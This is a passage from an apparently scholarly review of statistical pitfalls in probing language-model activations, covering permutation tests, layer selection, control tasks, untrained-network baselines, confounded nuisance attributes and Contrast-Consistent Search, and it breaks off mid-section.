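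A probe can score well on held-out data by using regularities that the training and test sets share. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts that GPT-4o wrote from templates. They point out that the training and test texts came from the same generator and prompts, so test accuracy may not carry over to other text. Any stylistic habit that correlates with the label would help the probe on both sets.

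### Shuffled labels

A researcher can estimate how much separation chance alone would produce by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis. In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) train a classifier, project the data onto its direction and measure the separation between the classes. They then shuffle the labels, train a new classifier and measure the separation again. If k of B shuffles give a separation at least as large as the original, (k + 1)/(B + 1) is a valid p-value.

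Their example used two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The classifier separated them clearly, but the degree of separation was similar to what it achieved across 100 shuffles of the samples.

Retraining the classifier for each shuffle is essential. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, keeping the old direction and shuffling only the labels would typically give a d′ of about 0.14. The original value of 9 would then look highly significant, although it came from noise.

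A significant result shows that the classes differ in some way, but not necessarily in their means. Wei and colleagues compared Gaussian data with data that had the same mean but heavier tails. A test based on the distance between the means found no difference, but one based on the t statistic gave a significant result. With equal class sizes, d′ is the t statistic multiplied by a constant, so it can also be significant when the means are equal. This could happen if one set of prompts had more varied wording than the other, even with no average shift towards the concept.

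Retraining the probe for each shuffle need not take long. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations, so once that matrix is computed, each shuffle takes a single multiplication. A thousand shuffles with 1,000 examples per class and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

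### The best of many layers

Researchers often test every layer and report the best one. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 81%. Held-out data does not prevent this if researchers use the same test set to choose the layer and to score it.

With 100 test examples per class, the AUROC of a worthless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 32 independent worthless directions, one for each layer of a 32-layer model, would average 0.58. Such a model may also have 1,024 attention heads, the units within layers that move information between tokens. The best of 1,024 such directions, one for each head, would average 0.63.

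The usual correction is to apply the same selection to the shuffled data. For each shuffle, the researcher refits the probe at every layer and keeps only the highest score. The reported maximum must exceed most of these scores. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, is simpler but too strict when neighbouring layers give similar results.

Each shuffle must assign the same labels at every layer to preserve the correlations between layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this method to compare all pairs of layers from two models, and identifies it with Westfall and Young's 1993 "maxT" procedure. The paper also rescales the maximum so that the significance threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. In the example with 1,024 heads, the 5% threshold is about 0.66, so a best AUROC of 0.80 would become (0.80 − 0.66)/(1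 − 0.66) = 0.41.

A correction for chance has to match the claim being tested. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the depth at which a property of proteins becomes decodable, and requires five consecutive layers to exceed their thresholds. Shuffling separately for each layer would make chance runs of five look rarer than they are. Each layer has its own threshold because probes can fit noise more easily in some layers than in others. The paper measures the error rate by treating each shuffled result in turn as the real one and counting how often the five-layer rule finds an onset.

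Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how much selection can inflate a score. Robbani searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, an open language model, for places where the distances between representations of demographic groups match the differences between those groups' answers in real surveys, and scored each location by rank correlation. When the groups were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among the 1,024 attention heads was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group.

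For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74. When Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the best head often changed with the data. The best score was still significant for all six types of group after correction, but the held-out correlations are much better estimates of how strong the match is.

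The same issue arises when researchers try several token positions, recipes or penalties. They can avoid it by choosing among them on one part of the data and reporting the score on another, or by picking one measure in advance, as *Excess Separability* does.

### Random directions

Comparing a concept direction with random ones tests whether almost any direction would separate the classes, which can happen if the classes differ greatly. If their averages were 64 noise standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically capture 1/64 of that distance, giving a d′ of about 1, or an AUROC of 0.76. A fitted direction with the same AUROC would then be no better than a typical random one.

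Comparing a concept direction with random directions makes sense only on new data, because the comparison doesn't protect against overfitting. In the pure-noise example, the class averages typically differ by only 0.14 along a random direction, but by 9.05 along the difference of means. The difference of means would beat every random direction on the training data because it is the only one fitted to the labels.

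The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of removing a direction from the activations with the effect of removing each of 500 random directions, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. It corrects for having run eight such tests.

Attention heads might score higher than the residual stream merely because their outputs have 128 dimensions rather than 4,096. To test this, Robbani searched 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of the residual stream in the same way. For religion and party, the held-out correlation was 0.44 for heads, 0.17 for the residual stream and 0.18 for the random projections. Heads scored highest for five of the six types of group, so their size does not explain the advantage.

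Beating random directions is weak evidence that a direction represents a particular concept. Directions without the relevant content can match published scores, as happens with probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed on new examples by memorizing something that recurs in them, such as particular words. Ordinary shuffling does not measure this ability, because it gives a word like "run" a random label each time it appears, so memorizing one occurrence does not help with the next.

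In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same throughout the training and test data. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

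| Representation and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the larger network were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could memorize far more. Reducing the number of hidden units improved selectivity, but dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably do so. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because word identities are easier to read from layer 1.

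*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions whether the two accuracies are comparable, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The best approach to the control task is therefore to memorize each word's tag, which isn't enough for real sentences.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task reflects only the probe. Its method trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% accuracy on a control task, so its selectivity was low, but other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learned little. Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a representation can make words easy or hard to identify.

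The control task for a concept direction needs to fit the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help the model reach the answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can memorize positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

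The probes' AUROC was higher with real labels than with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers. The probes therefore detect something besides position. A similar control for honesty would shuffle labels only among statements with the same topic or length.

### Random concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, a test for concept directions in image classifiers, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get a direction for stripes, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish striped images from random ones. They then calculated, for each zebra image, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it would.

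A random set of images also gives a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set of comparison images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. This rules out a result that depends on one lucky choice of comparison images.

TCAV's significance test does not check the choice of striped images, because these stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" images were a random set. With many comparison images, the difference of means would approach the difference between that set's average and the average of all images. The direction would be meaningless but consistent, and its TCAV score could differ from 0.5 in every run. A stricter test repeats the analysis with many random sets in place of the concept images and checks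 whether the real concept's score stands out from theirs.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, examined how much the results vary with the comparison images. The variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison images. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because some images are so close to the borderline between a positive and a negative effect that a tiny change in direction can switch them. Averaging the score over several runs reduces its variance. They therefore recommend one large comparison set for a stable direction, but several smaller ones for a stable TCAV score.

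### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the many tests it ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, later revised) reports a similar result for BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights instead of trained ones.

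The experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through the random network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% level. The paper notes that these correlations would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. Cases are harder when a probe clearly beats chance but not a random network.

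An appendix turns this into a test. It compares a probe on the trained network with the same kind of probe on 100 randomly initialized copies, and calculates the p-value with the same formula as for shuffled labels. The smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The appendix applies the test to three tasks:

- For sentiment, with 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of trained BERT clearly beat random guessing. None was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer to a difference.
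- For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks. The advantage was much smaller than the advantage over guessing the most common tag.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and kept its trained word vectors while randomizing the layers above them. The word vectors alone allowed a probe to predict about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The last trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

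*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between a measure and a claim. Estimation error includes sampling noise and uncorrected multiple tests, and standard statistics can deal with it. The nine-standard-deviation result in the pure-noise example is an error of this kind. In a mismatch, the measurement is correct but measures something other than what is claimed, for example when researchers treat the decodability of a label as evidence that the network computes it. More data would make such a result more precise but would not strengthen the support for the claim. Comparisons with random networks at least partly address this problem.

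A random network can succeed because it still receives the text. If every word has its own random vector, the average over a sentence contains part of each word's vector. With enough dimensions, a probe can predict sentiment without any trained layer by giving a positive weight to "wonderful" and a negative one to "dull". Abdelwahab and colleagues found something similar with trained word vectors. Shuffling the labels reduced their probes' accuracy to about 50%, so the probes were not just fitting noise. But the average of Llama-3-8B's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was enough to detect ambition with 87% accuracy.

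The paper on dead salmons notes that the part-of-speech result does not mean the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives passing through random layers. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one therefore tests whether training added something, not whether the information is present. A direction that fails this test may still be decodable, and the trained model may use it. A direction can also pass every test described here and have no effect on the model's output.

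How much a random network retains also depends on what the researcher randomizes. Randomizing all the weights tests what training as a whole contributes, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the rest tests what training the later layers contributes. Randomly rotating the activations cannot test a linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can reach exactly the same accuracy.

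Different comparisons can also give different impressions of the same network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by this comparison training seems to have added almost nothing. But the probe on the untrained network was also better at memorizing random tags, with 75.7% accuracy against 65.2% for the probe on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity, while the probe on ELMo had to rely on properties that the model had learned.

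## Experiments with correlated attributes

A direction can predict a label well on new data, beat every comparison with chance, and still respond to something other than the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two invented scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it, and let N be the same for the food. If the intended concept is sentiment about the service, then food sentiment is a nuisance attribute, a distinct property that may be correlated with the concept in the data. The scores are

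s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

With α = 0.8, reviews that criticize the service have an s₂ of 0 or 0.8, and reviews that praise it have an s₂ of 1 or 1.8. Every positive example scores above every negative one, so s₁ and s₂ both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone changes only the sentence about the food from criticism to praise, s₁ stays the same and s₂ rises by 0.8. Tests with held-out data or shuffled labels cannot reveal this problem, because s₂ separates the classes perfectly.

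If α is above 1, food affects the score more than service does. This lowers the AUROC only slightly if the two attributes usually agree. Suppose that food and service have the same sentiment in 90% of the reviews in each class. The score ranks a pair wrongly only if the positive review is one of the 10% with bad food and the negative review is one of the 10% with good food. That happens in 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99 however large α becomes. Even N alone, which contains nothing about the service, has an AUROC of 0.90.

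### The standard from psychological testing

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because there is no perfect measurement of anxiety or intelligence to check a test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss how to defend the claim that a test measures the attribute it is named after, a property called construct validity. They argue that the evidence has to come from many sources and that the result is a degree of validity rather than a yes-or-no answer.

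They also warn that a test can match its labels too well. Children's intelligence grows with age, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school children would be suspect, because children of different ages should overlap in intelligence. They also show that a test's correlation with the wrong attribute limits how much of its variance can reflect the right one. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The same reasoning applies to s₂, whose AUROC is 1. If food and service are uncorrelated and vary equally, food accounts for 0.8²/(1 + 0.8²) = 39% of the variance of s₂.

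Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish convergent from discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same attribute, and discriminant evidence is the absence of too much agreement with measures of other attributes. Their classic example of a test that fails is a social intelligence test from the George Washington University series. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.40 with different kinds of subtests in a test of general mental alertness. There was therefore no evidence that the social subtests measured anything separate from general ability.

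Accuracy and AUROC are convergent evidence for a concept direction because they measure agreement with human labels. Discriminant evidence needs some care because good food and good service tend to go together, so even a perfect service score would correlate with food. Klein requires that the score should not depend on the food once the service is held fixed.

### Why training can favour a mixture

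A probe will use a nuisance attribute that makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use one even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that each review's activation has one coordinate for service and one for food. When the two sentiments agree, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When they disagree, the writer is more emphatic about the service, and the activation is (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The service coordinate alone classifies every review correctly, with a margin of 1. But the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights service and food equally, has a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so a classifier that maximizes the margin uses this direction instead. If the food coordinate of the review at (1, 1) changes to −1, the review moves onto the boundary, even though its service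 coordinate is the same.

This result depends on where the exceptions lie. If they were at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), any weight on food would reduce the margin, and the best direction would be service alone. More generally, Kumar and colleagues show that a maximum-margin classifier always gives the nuisance coordinates some weight if the concept's own coordinates separate the classes perfectly and the nuisance coordinates also separate them among the examples nearest the ideal probe's boundary. When the concept occupies a single dimension, these conditions are also necessary. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough.

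The proof assumes that concept and nuisance occupy separate coordinates, which may not be true of real activations, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without that assumption. They tested a common method of deleting a concept from activations, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They applied it to classifiers trained not to use the concept, so the deletion should have changed nothing. One classifier detected number words in sentences, and the concept to delete was sentence length. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when length was more strongly correlated with number words. Accuracy fell because removing the probes' directions also removed the information needed for the task. Such a drop therefore doesn't prove that a model was using the concept, though some researchers take it as proof.

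### How large the mixture is in language models

Klein measured how much real concept directions depend on a nuisance, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The four pairs of concept and nuisance were

- service and food sentiment in restaurant reviews
- occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies
- negative sentiment and negation words in product reviews
- negative sentiment and first-person words in product reviews

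The agreement rate, the share of examples in each class whose nuisance value matches the class, was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in the training data. For two evenly split attributes, these rates correspond to correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. In each setting, Klein computed 70 directions per model from activations averaged over each text. The directions came from seven layers and three methods: difference of means, logistic regression with various penalties, and partial least squares regression.

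Klein measured sensitivity to the nuisance with pairs of texts in which an edit changes only the nuisance. Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography or by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models then judged each pair without being told which text was the original, and Klein discarded every pair that either model rejected. This left 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the gender edits, and the percentage for the product reviews was in between.

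Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score after such an edit, divided by the average gap between the two concept classes. It is 0 if the edits cause no net shift and 1 if changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept. For s₂, it equals α. As a control, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 on the same scale.

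The table gives the results at an agreement rate of 0.9. The range covers directions whose AUROC is statistically equivalent to the best AUROC, to within 0.01. The rank correlation covers all directions whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the best.

| Concept and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Nuisance sensitivity of equally accurate directions | Rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
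| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | −0.43 |
| | Gemma | 0.979 | 0.25 to 0.63 | −0.61 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | +0.11 |
| | Gemma | 0.998 | 0.11 to 0.33 | +0.38 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.26 |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 0.02 to 0.11 | −0.40 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | −0.44 |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.00 |

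In the restaurant reviews, changing what a review said about the food could move the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. When Klein tested Qwen's most accurate directions only on reviews that rated food and service differently, their AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, so some ranked service worse than chance. In the biographies, 65 of the 70 directions for Qwen were equivalent to the best. Gender hardly affected the scores from some of these directions, but in others it had two fifths as much effect as occupation.

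The rank correlations are mostly negative, so more accurate directions tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance. Accuracy was therefore some help in the reviews, but in the biographies the more accurate directions tended to be more sensitive. A researcher who has not measured the nuisance cannot know which case applies. Testing whether a direction responds to the concept doesn't show how sensitive it is to the nuisance either. Edits to the service sentence moved the scores of all the most accurate restaurant directions by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes, but the sensitivity of these directions to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the agreement rates.

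### Correlation in the data and overlap in the model

In ordinary product reviews, negation words appear in 64% of negative examples and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein imposed the same agreement rate of 0.9 on these two nuisance attributes, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. So the correlation in the training data mattered, and an attribute did not need a natural connection with sentiment for a probe to pick it up.

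A nuisance can also affect the score because the model represents it in a direction similar to the concept's. Suppose that an activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are vectors of length 1 with cosine c, and that T and N have correlation r in the training data. The difference of means is then u + rv. Changing N moves the activation by v, which changes the score by c + r, while changing T changes it by 1 + rc. The sensitivity is therefore

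(c + r) / (1 + rc)

If the directions are perpendicular and r = 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.8. Klein found a sensitivity of about 0.75 for all three recipes in a simulation of this kind. If the training data are uncorrelated, the sensitivity is c, so balancing the data does not help a difference of means when the model's own directions overlap.

Klein's results at an agreement rate of 0.5 are consistent with this. For the biographies and product reviews, the sensitivity of the most accurate directions was never more than 0.08 in either direction. For Qwen on the restaurant reviews, it reached 0.28. The service and food directions there had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and this overlap predicted the sensitivity of the difference of means with an average error of 0.11. A logistic probe can partly avoid the overlap by using weights perpendicular to v. With balanced restaurant data, the best logistic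 probe had a sensitivity of 0.13 for Qwen and about 0 for Gemma.

A net shift near zero can also result from shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. With balanced restaurant data, the median sensitivity for Qwen was 0.07, but it was 0.25 when Klein averaged the absolute size of the changes. Placebo edits gave 0.06, although they changed less of the text than the crowd workers' edits did.

### Choosing a less sensitive direction

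Researchers often cannot collect balanced data, but they may be able to label the nuisance in the data they have. Klein tested whether those labels are enough to choose a better direction without edited texts. The most successful rule was to pick the direction with the highest AUROC on the exceptions, the examples whose nuisance value does not match their class. Kumar and colleagues had proposed a similar check, which compares a classifier's accuracy on such exceptions with that of a classifier trained on data where the nuisance never varies.

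Klein also added 35 probes to the candidates. Before training them, Klein used the nuisance labels to estimate the nuisance's direction within each class and removed it from the activations. The table shows the sensitivity of the chosen direction at an agreement rate of 0.9, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Concept and nuisance | Highest AUROC overall | Highest AUROC on exceptions | Highest AUROC on exceptions, with the added probes |
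|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

The improvement came with a small drop in AUROC, at most 0.012 on average without the added probes and 0.007 with them. A rule that instead chose the score with the weakest link to the nuisance within each class was less reliable and raised the sensitivity to negation. High AUROC on the exceptions does not prove that a direction is good, since a score of −N, which contains only the nuisance, ranks them perfectly.

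Each experiment tests only one nuisance attribute, chosen in advance, so a direction unaffected by food could still depend on the length of the review or the price of the meal. The judges also make mistakes. For the restaurant reviews, Klein could compare them with human labels, and 94% of the pairs that both judges accepted were correct. But they also rejected half of the correct pairs, so the remaining pairs may be unusual. Two other language models labeled 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as faulty, often because the new wording made the opinion weaker or stronger. The choice of judge changed the size of the effects only for the restaurant reviews, and the ranking of the directions stayed much the same throughout.

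An agreement rate of 0.9 is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, but for first-person words it is purely a stress test. Strong confounds also occur naturally. For instance, in studies of whether models recognize a test, the test prompts can look different from ordinary ones. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts fell from over 99% accuracy to between 18% and 37% on cleaned versions that kept the original surface patterns.

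Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, report a more reassuring result for weaker correlations. They generated sentences with known sentiment, subject area, voice and tense, and varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science. The probes' scores matched the correct labels about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, but less well above that. Klein's agreement rate of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, yet the most accurate restaurant directions for Qwen had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54.

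Part of the difference may come from the measure Mueller and colleagues used, which was the correlation between a probe's score and the label. For s₂, this correlation is 1/√(1 + α²) on test data in which the two attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It is still 0.96 at α = 0.3, so a probe can pick up a fair amount of a nuisance attribute before the correlation drops noticeably.

### Probes that never saw the concept

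Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to show how much ordinary probes depend on correlated features by removing the concept from the training data. They used ResNet50, a common image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing it. Finally, they trained a new probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from other images without the object.

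The new probe's training data contained no dogs. Such probes still averaged 74% accuracy on real examples, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the new and ordinary probes' directions for the same object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between ordinary probes for two related objects, sink and toilet. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

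The 74% proves that a probe can be fairly accurate without training on any examples of its concept. It does not show how much of the ordinary probe's 81% is spurious, because the new probe learned from images selected with the ordinary one. Suppose that the activations of images without dogs form a round Gaussian cloud, and we collect the images that score highest along some direction v. Their average differs from the cloud's only along v, since the selection does not affect any perpendicular direction. With enough images, the difference of means points along v, whether v represents dogs, lawns or nothing in particular. Real activations are not round and 50 images are few, so the match is imperfect, but some similarity is guaranteed. The cosine for sink and toilet is therefore the wrong baseline, because neither of those probes was used to select the other's training images. Repeating the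 procedure from random directions would show how much similarity the selection produces by itself.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, demonstrated this kind of copying with whole networks. Wallace briefly trained a network to sort images into ten classes, reaching 63.1% accuracy, then kept only the training images it got wrong and used its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these errors reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues, whose earlier experiments Wallace was discussing, replied with an example of how this could happen. If the original network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label green images as frogs, and the new network will learn the same association.

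The new network can inherit legitimate features in the same way. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". Another network, trained only on those labeled pictures, recognized 91% of real digits. The clothing pictures contained no digits that a background could be correlated with, but the labels still conveyed information about the shapes of digits.

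The false positives in *Probing the Probes* seem to contain both kinds of feature. Those for "building" often show sky and those for "car" show roads, which appear alongside the concept but aren't part of it. Those for "dog" tend to show other animals, which share parts of a dog's appearance, such as fur and four legs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, so their definition includes both kinds, such as a dog's snout and the lawn in the background.

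The paper also reports that on Kim and colleagues' TCAV test, the dog directions scored about 70% for dog breeds and roughly 50% for most other classes, so they capture something about dogs. But TCAV has the same weakness as accuracy. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a concept's TCAV score also includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

The best evidence for spurious correlation comes from changing the backgrounds. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one that did not contain the object, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Pasting an object into another scene may also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the loss of its usual background. But probes trained to respond to the part of the image containing the object dropped only from 63% to 59% on the same images, so the pasting had not erased the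 object. Pasting each object onto a different but typical background, such as a car onto another road, would show how much of the larger drop comes from the pasting itself.

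## The search for a truth direction without labels

Researchers want to know what a model represents as true, as opposed to what it outputs. Labels for this may not exist, because human labels record what people believe, and people can't label questions that are too hard for them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few features of a model's activations other than truth to satisfy this constraint.

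### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It adds each answer to the question to make a contrast pair, xᵢ⁺ (ending in "Yes") and xᵢ⁻ (ending in "No"). One of the two texts is true, but CCS uses no label showing which.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". To see the effect of this normalization, suppose that an activation is

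h = cᵢ + a·y + a·tᵢ·u

Here cᵢ is the content of the question, a is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and tᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. The vector y is the shift caused by the answer word, and u is the shift caused by truth. The difference within a pair is 2y + 2tᵢu. If "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, tᵢ averages zero, so normalization removes 2y and leaves 2tᵢu. If "Yes" is correct for a share q of the questions, the variance left along u is 4q(1 − q) times what it is in the balanced case, which is 36% at q = 0.9 and zero if "Yes" is always correct.

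A linear probe then converts each normalized activation into a probability that the text is true. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two texts, training minimizes the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, is small only when one of the two is near 0. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method's answer depends on the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 here, so the answer is "Yes".

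Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, which takes the first principal component of the normalized pair differences and classifies each pair by the sign of its score on that component. In the formula above, all the differences lie along u, so this component would be the truth direction.

They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had trained on most of these datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the PCA variant 70.1%. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a logistic probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS directions also transferred between datasets, and those found on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy.

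Burns and colleagues still used labels to balance the classes and to decide which end of the direction means "true", which the loss doesn't determine. They chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe how one could, in principle, settle this without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

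### Why a low loss does not identify truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any two-valued property of the questions, not just truth. For example, a property h could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the probe is optimal even though its "answers" are the values of h.

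Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value, for any chosen set of questions, reverses the probe's answers to those questions. The consistency term stays the same because only the sign inside the square changes. The original confidence term can change because it rewards values near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With that correction, the pair (0.9, 0.2) and its reversal (0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.02. So for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

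The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. A linear probe in thousands of dimensions can fit almost any answers to a few hundred training questions, so linearity restricts it little on the training data. On new questions, a probe can still succeed by using any feature that the model represents in the right form. Whether training finds truth or another such feature then depends on how strongly the model represents each.

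### Distractors that capture the direction

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractors to the prompts. In one experiment, they gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a claim that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word in the positive and negative versions of each question.

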